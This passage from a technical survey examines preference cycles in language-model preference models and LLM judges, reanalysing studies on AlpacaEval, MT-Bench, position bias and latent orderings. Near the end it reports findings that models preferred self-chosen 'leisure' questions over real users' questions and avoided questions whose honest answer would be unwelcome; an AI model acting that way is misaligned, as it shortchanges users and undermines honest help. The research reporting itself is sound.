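Nash learning can respond to a cycle only if the preference model can represent one. The general preference model from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can represent cycles because it describes each response by a list of numbers instead of a single reward. It adds two components to a language model. One produces the list, and the other uses the prompt to set the weight of each pair of numbers. The language model processes each response only once, so comparing twenty responses with one another takes 20 passes, whereas a model that processes two responses together would need 190.

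To test the general preference model, they constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For example, one response could beat another on honesty, while a third beat the first on helpfulness. The general preference model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly in all four of the resulting datasets, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%.

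The paper compares the Bradley–Terry result to random guessing, but a single reward can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If the test covered all three equally, the highest score a Bradley–Terry model could get was 66.7%, and three of the four Bradley–Terry scores were close to that. The experiment shows that the general preference model can learn cycles, but it isn't evidence that people have them, because the researchers made the cycles by judging different pairs on different qualities.

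The general preference model also scored higher on RewardBench, a collection of ordinary preference tests. Huang and colleagues later retrained both kinds of model and found a smaller advantage.

| Language model used | Experiment | Bradley–Terry | Best general preference model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Original | 74.85% | 82.29% | 7.44 points |
| Gemma-2B | Repeat | 79.76% | 80.99% | 1.23 points |
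| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 90.56% | 91.90% | 1.34 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeat | 90.46% | 91.14% | 0.68 points |

For Gemma, most of the change came from a higher Bradley–Terry score. The repeat experiment tried only lists of two and four numbers, while the original got its best result with six. With two or four numbers, the general preference model scored between 80% and 81% in both experiments.

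The benefits for a language model trained on these preferences are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report 12 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares responses with those of GPT-4-turbo. Training with the general preference model gave a higher win rate than training with a Bradley–Terry reward in all 12. But it also produced longer responses, which judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower in 10 of the 12.

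Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the general preference model. They tested both models on sets of four UltraFeedback responses, in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, as the models learned the three pairs that included the best response, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned the pairs with the best response faster than a general preference model with four numbers per response, and its final accuracy was higher. With only two numbers per response, the general preference model failed to learn the cycle.

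On RewardBench 2, a harder test in which the model must usually pick the best of four responses, the hybrid model averaged 57.63% with Gemma and 70.95% with Llama, compared with 56.40% and 70.10% for the best alternatives. Huang and colleagues emphasize the category with several equally good answers, where the hybrid model led by 0.98 points with both language models. The scores in that category are all multiples of 1/102, so the lead appears to be a single question. Removing parts of the hybrid model changed its average by up to 1.14 points, and two of the removals improved the Llama average, by 0.37 and 0.58 points. An advantage of about one point is therefore weak evidence that representing cycles helps, especially since picking the best of four responses does not test for cycles.

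Their training method for language models, a variant of SPPO, changes the balance between the reward and the cyclic part from round to round. In the recommended setting, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third, while the reward has extra weight throughout. With preferences from the Llama-based hybrid model, this setting gave a length-corrected win rate of 41.90% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Normal weights for both parts gave 40.62%, almost the same as the 40.56% from a plain Bradley–Terry reward. Reversing the schedule, so that the cyclic part had the extra weight, lowered the result to 38.66%. With the Gemma-based preference models, the hybrid model at normal weights beat Bradley–Terry by 43.00% to 40.08%. But the Llama results suggest that language models benefited mostly from the reward and gained little from learning the cyclic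 part.

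## How often language models' preferences form cycles

Cycles are uncommon when a judge sees each pair of responses in both orders and has to pick a winner. In two studies that used roughly this method, between 0.25% and 4% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Some published rates are above 20%, mostly because the researchers also counted inconsistent ties.

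### Cycles among three models' responses

AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rates against a fixed baseline model, which assumes that, of two models, the one that does better against the baseline would also win a direct comparison. To test this assumption, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a judge compare 20 models with each other, using their responses to AlpacaEval's instructions.

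The judges were two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old. Each judge compared every pair of responses in both orders, twice per order, and the verdict was the average of the four probabilities. The table shows the results for four groups of three models, with each model's win rate against AlpacaEval's baseline in brackets.

| Models | GPT-4-Turbo: with ties | GPT-4-Turbo: cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo: with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo: cycles only |
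|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

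The "with ties" columns give Xu and colleagues' main measure, the percentage of non-transitive cases. Any verdict between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie. Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a tie or a loss have 27 possible outcomes. Thirteen of these are consistent with a ranking that allows ties, and the other 14 are non-transitive. Only two of the 14 are cycles. The rest involve at least one tie, as when the judge prefers A to B but judges C equal to both.

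The "cycles only" columns come from a second count without the tie band. Only a verdict of exactly 0.5 is a tie in this count, and such verdicts are so rare that almost everything left in it is a cycle.

### Is the weaker judge close to chance?

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates of 21% to 23% look close to the 25% that coin flips would give, but the 25% applies only to a judge that never ties. Suppose a judge declares a tie at random in a share t of comparisons and tosses a coin in the rest. The expected share of non-transitive triples is then

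(1 − t)³/4 + 3t(1 − t)²/2 + 3t²(1 − t).

The three terms cover triples with no ties, one tie and two ties. The total is 25% if the judge never ties and 52% if it ties a third of the time. It falls below 25% only if the judge ties in more than 90% of comparisons.

GPT-3.5-Turbo tied very often. It had a strong position bias, so its verdicts in the two orders tended to cancel out, and the averages clustered around 0.5. We therefore can't tell from its rate of 21% to 23% alone whether it chose at random and nearly always tied, or had some consistent preferences and tied less often.

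The count without the tie band is easier to interpret, because coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates of 0.25% to 1.99% are far below that. With 805 AlpacaEval instructions in each of the four groups, the percentages correspond to 42 cycles in 3,220 triples for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 43 for GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge. The finding that the weaker judge is less transitive therefore disappears when ties are left out and only cycles are counted.

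Having few cycles in its preferences doesn't make GPT-3.5-Turbo a good judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that once its position bias cancels out, the small preferences that remain come from other fixed biases, such as favoring longer responses. A bias toward length doesn't create cycles.

### More cycles among close rivals

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common when the three models being compared were similar in quality. It produced two cycles in 805 triples when the models were far apart, and 23 when their win rates were within five points of each other. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all sets of three from the 20 models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, cycles showed no clear relation to the gaps between models.

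The number of cycles therefore depends on which responses are compared. A competent judge will produce few cycles when comparing a strong model's responses with a weak model's. The same judge will produce more when all the responses come from one model, as in ContraSolver's experiments, because they are likely to be closer in quality.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, counting cycles treats a verdict of 0.49 for A over C the same as a verdict of 0. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a second metric, the soft non-transitivity deviation, which measures how far the three verdicts are from what the Bradley–Terry model would allow.

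For three options A, B and C, the soft deviation compares the verdict on each pair with a prediction based on the verdicts on the other two pairs. If s(A, B) is the log-odds of preferring A to B, the Bradley–Terry model requires s(A, B) = s(A, C) − s(B, C). Converting this difference into a probability gives the prediction for A over B. (The formula in the paper lacks a minus sign, so taken literally it gives the probability of B over A.) The soft deviation is the average, over the three pairs, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual verdicts.

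The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, a win for the first response or a win for the second. The divergence is the average of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint. It is zero if the prediction is exactly right, and at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

The invented judge from earlier sections shows how the measure behaves.

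| Responses | Verdict and prediction, first over second | Second over third | First over third | Soft deviation | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, E | 0.75 and 0.69 | 0.72 and 0.65 | 0.85 and 0.89 | 0.002 | No |
| A, B, C | 0.82 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.34 | 0.70 and 0.93 | 0.072 | No |
| A, B, D | 0.82 and 0.31 | 0.65 and 0.15 | 0.45 and 0.89 | 0.133 | Yes |

A, B and C have a substantial deviation although they form no cycle, because the measure tests the stricter Bradley–Terry model.

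GPT-4-Turbo's average deviation rose from 0.112 for the group of models that were far apart to 0.143 for the close rivals, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's was about 0.26 for all four groups. Xu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the weaker judge is less transitive, but position bias may account for much of the difference. Their formula computes the deviation before averaging over the judge's calls, so it appears to use verdicts that still contain this bias. If it used GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged verdicts instead, those close to 0.5 would produce deviations close to zero.

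Position bias alone can produce a large deviation. For example, a judge with no preferences might give whichever response comes first a probability of 0.95. If it sees A before B, B before C, and A before C, it gives a probability of 0.95 to A over B, B over C, and A over C. The last two probabilities imply that A over B should be 0.5 instead of 0.95.

### No cycles in the ranking of models

Cycles on single instructions need not lead to cycles between models. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, none of the 1,140 triples among the 20 models formed a cycle. One would expect this if only a small share of the verdicts on single instructions are cyclic and these cycles point in different directions.

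The result depended on averaging four calls for each comparison. A second analysis used one randomly chosen call instead and found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Over 50 repetitions of this analysis, the soft deviation of the models' overall win rates averaged 0.00054, compared with 0.00040 for the full data. Both numbers are much smaller than the deviations on single instructions.

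Even without a cycle, the ranking depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models had the same rank every time. They attribute this to milder violations of transitivity. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two seem equally good, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

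A consistent judge could produce these three win rates. Suppose it ranks the responses of GPT-4-Turbo (T), GPT-4o (O) and Claude 3 Opus (C) in a strict order on every instruction, but the order varies: T, O, C on 40% of instructions, T, C, O on 10%, O, T, C on 22%, O, C, T on 6%, and C, O, T on 22%. T then beats O on exactly 50% of instructions, O beats C on 68%, and T beats C on 72%. Win rates for whole models can therefore depart from the Bradley–Terry model even if the judge follows a perfect reward function on each instruction.

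Comparing every model with every other avoids having to choose a baseline. When Xu and colleagues did this and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, the ranking agreed slightly better with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' responses. The change in method raised Kendall's τ from 0.821 to 0.863 after a correction for response length. With 20 models, this means the ranking matched the human one on four more of the 190 pairs.

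### Reasoning before the verdict

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed more cycles when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. In the group of close rivals, the number of non-transitive triples rose from 23 to 47 in the count without a tie band, even though the judge's verdicts became less sensitive to position. On the first pair of models, for example, it picked the same response in both orders on 572 of the 805 instructions, up from 473.

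They also gave the judge a checklist of yes/no questions for each instruction, which GPT-4-Turbo had written in advance. When the judge did not reason, the checklist left the count at 23 and lowered the count with ties only from 68 to 64. Allowing a judge that did reason to declare ties raised the count without the tie band from 47 to 92, but the extra cases probably include many inconsistent ties, since a declared tie can give a verdict of 0.5.

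In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found a similar effect in two other judges. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, which they treated as 160 prompts with six responses each, giving up to 3,200 triples of responses. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the two answers in two ways. The first method averaged the probabilities and then picked a winner. The second picked a winner in each order and recorded a tie if the winners differed.

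| Judge | How the two orders were combined | Non-transitive: with reasoning | Non-transitive: without | Accuracy: with reasoning | Accuracy: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Average the probabilities | 0.7% | 0.3% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | Pick a winner in each order | 2.6% | 2.2% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average the probabilities | 4.0% | 2.3% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pick a winner in each order | 23.4% | 21.8% | 76.2% | 63.0% |

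Accuracy means agreement with human judges on the 1,132 pairs where the humans were unanimous. In every row, reasoning made the judge more accurate but less transitive. Transitivity is therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy, even when comparing the same judge with and without reasoning on the same responses.

The differences in transitivity are small, though. For GPT-4o with averaged probabilities, the difference is 0.4 percentage points, or about 13 triples out of 3,200. Reasoning also doesn't always improve accuracy. On RewardBench, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.5% to 88.6% when the probabilities were averaged.

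Reasoning also made the judges more decisive. On MT-Bench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers within a single comparison fell from 0.114 to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may help explain the extra cycles. If a judge is almost certain of its choice in both orders but picks a different response in each, the average is very close to 0.5, and a trivial difference in confidence decides the winner. A less decisive judge's answers would keep more information about which response it prefers overall.

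The table again shows how much the measured rate depends on ties. Llama-3.1-8B's rate falls from 23.4% to 4.0% when the probabilities are averaged first, although the judge's answers are the same. The definition used by Wang, Zhang and Choi counts inconsistent ties as violations under both methods. Averaged probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so most of the 4.0% should be cycles. The 23.4% includes many triples in which Llama gave contradictory answers when the responses were swapped.

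### Cycles from separate scores

Judges that score each response separately produced almost no violations. Cycles are impossible if each response has one fixed score, but Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried comparing whole distributions of scores. A judge asked for a score from 1 to 9 gives each number some probability. One can then prefer the response that is more likely to score higher when a score is drawn at random from each response's distribution.

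This rule can produce a cycle even when each response's score distribution stays the same. Suppose the judge is equally likely to give response A a score of 2, 4 or 9, response B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and response C a score of 3, 5 or 7. Each response averages 5, and A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. Mathematicians call this the puzzle of intransitive dice.

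In practice, GPT-4o's score distributions gave non-transitive results in only 0.6% of triples with reasoning and 0.2% without, and Llama-3.1-8B's did so in at most 0.1%. Llama was about as accurate with scores as with direct comparisons, reaching 81.5% with scores and no reasoning. GPT-4o was less accurate with scores, even though they gave fewer contradictions than direct comparisons. Its best result with scores was 83.6%, from average scores, compared with 87.3% from direct comparisons.

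### Higher rates for long answers

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports higher rates of cycles, not counting ties. Its dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, and most of the answers come from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Three language models chose between pairs of answers to the same question. Each model judged each pair three times, and the majority verdict counted. The rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

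These rates are probably not the share of all triples that are cyclic, because some triples cannot test transitivity. Jahan and colleagues call a triple "not testable" if the judge prefers B to both A and C, or prefers both of them to B, because comparing A with C cannot then create a contradiction. The third comparison can close a cycle only if the first two form a chain, such as A over B and B over C.

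If the rates cover only such chains, the right comparison is with 50%, not 25%, since a coin flip would close half of the chains. We can also convert the rates. Every cyclic triple contains a chain through B, but in a triple with a strict order this happens only if B is in the middle, which is true of a third of them if the labels have nothing to do with quality. A share r of cyclic triples therefore appears as

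3r / (1 + 2r).

As shares of all triples, the rates of 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% would be about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%. GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout would then be close to the range of 0.8% to 4.1% that Gupta and Kumar found for summaries, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would be somewhat above it. If Jahan and colleagues did count all triples, their published rates need no conversion, and long answers produce many more cycles than the other material.

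The three judges differed much less in accuracy than in how often they violated transitivity. In a separate test on a sample of the dataset, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference in 69.4% of pairs, Llama-4-Scout in 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 68.3%. Gemini was only about one point less accurate than GPT-4o, but its rate of violations was more than three times as high. Position bias may have contributed to this gap, because swapping the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about two points and barely changed GPT-4o's. The description of the transitivity test includes no mention of swapping the answers.

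### Choosing between outcomes and tasks

A model that judges responses applies someone else's standard, such as helpfulness. Researchers also ask models for their own choices, for instance between two events in the world or two tasks to work on. Cycles in these choices are not errors of judgment in the same sense, because there may be no correct answer, but a money pump could still exploit them.

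*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave models descriptions of two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The earlier comparison of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on sets of Dominion cards was consistent with this, but it covered only two models.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeated the test with choices that the models had to act on. They object that models in *Utility Engineering* only stated their preferences. In their own experiments, a model picked one of two questions or tasks and then had to answer it or begin work on it. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released more capable models.

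One experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, such as explanations of concepts, relationship advice and ethical judgments. Nine categories came from the question-and-answer website Quora. The tenth consisted of "leisure" questions, which were based on essays that models had produced when told to write about anything they wanted. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a question that each essay could answer. The researchers split the questions into 20 sets, each with one question per category, and had every model compare all the pairs within each set. Each set forms a tournament of ten questions with 120 triples, which makes 2,400 triples per model if the model answered every time.

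The second experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors. The researchers again formed 20 sets, this time with one task from each sector. Because the tasks were long, the researchers cut off each model's work after 300 tokens, without telling the model in advance.

On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to have a smaller share of cyclic triples. The correlation between this share and a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, was −0.67, so capability accounts for a little under half of the variation between models in a straight-line fit. Other measures of capability gave trends in the same direction.

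### Is it capability or position bias?

The model saw each pair only once, in a random order, which makes the count sensitive to position bias in a way that the experiments with both orders are not. If a model always picked the first option, the random order would decide every comparison like a coin toss, and a quarter of the triples would be cyclic regardless of the model's preferences.

Some of the models came close to choosing by position alone. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's bias was equivalent to odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose bias would raise a 50% chance of choosing an option to 76% or more.

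| Experiment | Models left | Correlation between capability and cycles | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 (p < 0.01) | −0.65 (p < 0.01) |
| Quora questions, without strongly biased models | 14 | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| Work tasks, without strongly biased models | 13 | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

The ordinary correlation for the Quora questions fell only a little, but the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, was no longer significant. Little evidence of a trend remained for the work tasks. With 13 or 14 models, only a strong relation would show up reliably, so a weaker one may exist.

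Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model that contradicts itself is incoherent whether the cause is position bias or something else. That is reasonable for judging how consistent a model's choices will be in use, where the options usually appear in only one order. But ContraSolver's argument concerns whether a model has a stable order of preference, which position bias could hide. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the results would help to separate the preference from the bias.

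Chance also affects the counts. The models chose once per pair, at a temperature of 1, which means each choice was sampled from the model's full range of possible answers. Single choices can form a cycle even if the probabilities behind them follow a reward function, and weak preferences make this more likely. For example, if three options have equally spaced rewards and a model prefers each to the next with probability 0.6, it picks the first over the third with probability 0.69, and single choices form a cycle 22% of the time. With a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6, they form a cycle 2% of the time.

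More capable models had stronger preferences. The correlation between capability and the average strength of preference was 0.51 for the Quora questions and 0.55 for the work tasks. Part of the fall in cycles could therefore come from more decisive choices rather than from any change in how well a reward function describes the underlying probabilities.

Models that reasoned before answering had much less position bias, averaging 94 Elo points on the Quora questions compared with 230 for those that did not. (A bias of 200 points corresponds to the 76% in the cutoff.) Most of the highest-scoring models reasoned, so some of the apparent effect of capability may be due to reasoning. The lower bias need not conflict with the finding that reasoning increases cycles among judges of responses, because averaging over both orders had already removed much of the position bias from those judgments, leaving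 less for reasoning to reduce.

### Consistent choices and coherent values

If a model's choices between ten questions contain no cycle, one number per question can summarise them, but those numbers may not guide the model's other behaviour. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues describe several studies that found this kind of gap between models' choices and their other behaviour.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them, but this had no reliable effect. If the preferences worked like a person's, one would expect at least some models to try harder for outcomes they ranked highly. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that different models state almost identical values, but their behavior often doesn't match those values. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin,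 Tang and colleagues compared stated and revealed preferences and found only moderate internal coherence.

These results do not show that the models' preferences were cyclic. A model could rank outcomes without any cycles when asked and still not follow that ranking when it carries out tasks. Tests for cycles detect contradictions within one kind of choice, but coherent values would also require different kinds of choice to agree.

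We also can't infer what a model prefers from the fact that its preferences are consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all the models it tested avoided risk in economic choices, but to very different degrees. Two models could therefore disagree about whether to accept a gamble even if neither one's preferences formed cycles.

*AI Revealed Preferences* found that nearly all the models shared some strong preferences that a developer would not want. The models usually chose the leisure questions over questions that people had actually asked. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. After allowing for other features of the questions, this aversion lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, enough to reduce its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 14%. The aversion creates no cycles if it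 is consistent.

### Which rates can be compared

The table lists the rates for comparisons of responses. "Items" is the number of responses to each prompt.

| Study | Judge | Items | Order of presentation | What counts | Rate per triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Both, averaged | Cycles | 0.25%–2.86% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | Both, averaged | Cycles | 0.25%–1.99% |
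| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Both, averaged | Cycles and inconsistent ties | 3.98%–8.45% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | Both, averaged | Cycles and inconsistent ties | 20.87%–22.86% |
| Wang, Zhang and Choi | GPT-4o | 6 | Both, averaged | Mostly cycles | 0.3%–0.7% |
| Wang, Zhang and Choi | Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | Both, averaged | Mostly cycles | 2.3%–4.0% |
| Wang, Zhang and Choi | GPT-4o | 6 | Both, tie if they disagree | Cycles and inconsistent ties | 2.2%–2.6% |
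| Wang, Zhang and Choi | Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | Both, tie if they disagree | Cycles and inconsistent ties | 21.8%–23.4% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash | At least 3 | Not specified | Cycles, probably as a share of chains | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |

The rows for cycles and "mostly cycles" are the most comparable because they all average the two orders before picking a winner, and 25% is the right baseline for each. A difference between two studies may still come from the responses being compared rather than the model judging them. GPT-4-Turbo's rate varied more than tenfold depending on which three models' responses it was comparing.

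The rows that include ties define them differently. Xu and colleagues recorded a tie if the average was close to 0.5, while Wang, Zhang and Choi did so whenever the two orders gave different winners, even if the judge was far more confident in one of them. Neither set of rates can be compared with the 25% baseline. The choices between questions and tasks do not belong in the table because each pair was sampled only once, in one random order. Position bias and chance could both have added cycles that averaging would have removed.

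## What causes the cycles: noise, position bias or several orderings

A judge's verdicts can form a cycle because the verdicts vary at random, because the judge favours responses in one position, or because it applies more than one standard. Random variation and position bias can create cycles even if the judge ranks the responses in a strict order. An experimenter can start to separate the causes by repeating each comparison with the responses in both orders.

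### Random variation in single verdicts

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It prefers A to B with probability 0.82 and B to D with probability 0.65, so it must prefer A to D with probability 0.89. These preferences are acyclic. But if an experimenter samples only one verdict per pair, two of the possible outcomes are cycles:

- A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, with probability 0.82 × 0.65 × 0.106 = 0.056.
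- B beats A, D beats B and A beats D, with probability 0.18 × 0.35 × 0.894 = 0.056.

The judge therefore produces a cycle 11% of the time. The two directions are equally likely for every judge that follows this model. If a, b and d stand for e raised to the power of each response's reward, A beats B with probability a / (a + b), and each of the two cycles has probability

abd / [(a + b)(b + d)(d + a)].

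The invented judge from earlier sections has the same preferences except that it prefers D to A with probability 0.55. When it gives one verdict per pair, its verdicts form the first cycle 29% of the time and the second 3% of the time. A large imbalance between the two directions is therefore a sign that the judge does not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Repeated sampling makes the difference between the two judges clearer. The table shows how often their verdicts form a cycle when the experimenter takes the majority verdict from several samples for each pair.

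| Samples per pair | Judge that follows Bradley–Terry | Invented judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 32% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 39% |
| 11 | 0.14% | 54% |
| 101 | Practically 0% | 84% |

Taking three samples per pair, as Jahan and colleagues did for long answers, would leave over a third of the first judge's cycles in place. Weak preferences require far more samples. If a judge prefers one response with probability 0.51, it takes about 10,000 samples for the majority to favour that response 98% of the time. If three responses have exactly equal rewards, a quarter of the results are cycles for any odd number of samples.

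In *ContraSolver*, Zhang and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer tokens instead of sampling answers, so random sampling cannot explain the cycles in their graphs. It also can't explain cycles among pairs on which a judge's verdict never changes, like those on which Yagubyan's judges gave the same verdict fifty times.

"Noise" can also mean an error that the judge repeats. A judge may misread a pair and give the same wrong verdict every time. These errors may follow no pattern across pairs, but repeating the question will not expose them.

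### Position bias

A judge that always picks the first response produces cycles in a quarter of triples if the experimenter shows each pair in a random order. If the alphabetically earlier response always comes first, the same judge prefers A to everything, B to everything but A, and so on. Its preferences then contain no cycles, even though the judge ignored the text of every response.

A moderate position bias can create a cycle even in a fixed order. Suppose a judge gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and adds 0.48 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. This bias is the largest position effect that *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* measured. If the responses are always shown in alphabetical order, the judge is more likely to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

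| Shown first | Shown second | Log-odds for the first from rewards | Log-odds with bias | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | −0.40 | +0.08 | A |
| B | C | −0.20 | +0.28 | B |
| A | C | −0.60 | −0.12 | C |

The judge's rewards rank the responses C, B, A, but its verdicts form a cycle. More samples would only confirm the cycle, because the probabilities themselves are cyclic.

Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes the effect of position bias. The bias adds 0.48 in one order and subtracts 0.48 in the other, so the averages are again the differences in reward. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the same winners.

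Averaging over both orders of the responses does not remove the effect of anything that favours the same response in either position, such as its quality or length. A judge that weighs length differently in different comparisons can therefore still produce cycles.

### Testing for one noisy ordering

The third explanation is that a model contains several orderings, each free of cycles, and uses different ones in different comparisons. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In four tasks with 50 items each, the models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

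Each task has 1,225 pairs. Every model judged each pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, and the researchers sampled its choice repeatedly. They labelled the items with random letters and discarded any output that did not name either item in the pair.

The first question was whether one ordering with random noise could explain the choices. In the models considered, each item has a fixed score, the judge adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score, and the item with the higher total wins. Bradley–Terry is one such model, and all of them satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

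The test measures how far the choices depart from this condition. It ranks the items by their average probability of winning, then takes every three items i, j and k in that order and calculates

max(0, max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ) − pᵢₖ),

where pᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons in which i beats j. The average over all triples is the deficit.

Ranking the invented responses by their average probability of winning gives the order A, B, D, C, E. The triple A, B and D has a shortfall of 0.82 − 0.45 = 0.37, and the triple A, B and C has a shortfall of 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12. The other eight triples have none, so the deficit, averaged over all ten, is 0.049. The deficit does not count cycles, since A, B and C add to it without forming one and the cyclic triple A, C and D adds nothing.

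Random sampling would produce some deficit even if a model had a single ordering. To find out how much, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the probability that one item is chosen over another, based on the gap between their average win rates. The curve can have any shape that never falls as the gap grows. They used it to simulate 1,000 sets of choices, with the same number of comparisons per pair as in the real data, and compared the simulated deficits with the real one.

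The real deficit was significantly larger for nearly every model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. To check that mixing wordings and orders had not caused the result, the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. They list results for 27 of the 28 model-task pairs, and in all 27 the deficit was significantly too large in every combination.

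This check does not completely rule out position bias. Fixing the order meant that the lower-numbered item always came first, or always came second, so the bias was still in the data. A judge with a single ordering of the items and a constant bias can then violate strong stochastic transitivity, as in the example with rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Pooling the two orders solves this problem, since the average probability still rises with the difference in score, but the pooled data also mix the four wordings. Averaging the two orders within a single wording would solve both problems.

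A very small excess could come from using the gap in win rates to approximate the gap in hidden scores. For Qwen 3.6 on city populations, the excess was statistically significant but negligible, at 0.0002. The largest excess, 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas, is much harder to explain this way.

### Fitting several orderings

A mixture of consistent orderings can easily fail this test. Suppose a model follows the order A, B, C in 70% of comparisons and C, A, B in the rest. It always prefers A to B, but it prefers B to C and A to C only 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to prefer A to C every time. The majority choices don't form a cycle here, because with only two strict orders they always match the more common one. A majority cycle requires at least three orders, as in Condorcet's example.

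Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, which they call components. In each comparison, the model is assumed to pick component k with probability wₖ. It then either tosses a fair coin, with probability αₖ, or follows a Bradley–Terry model with that component's own rewards:

P(i beats j) = Σₖ wₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rᵢₖ − rⱼₖ)].

The coin toss covers models that refuse to choose and instead pick at random. The fitting method favours few components unless more are needed to fit the data.

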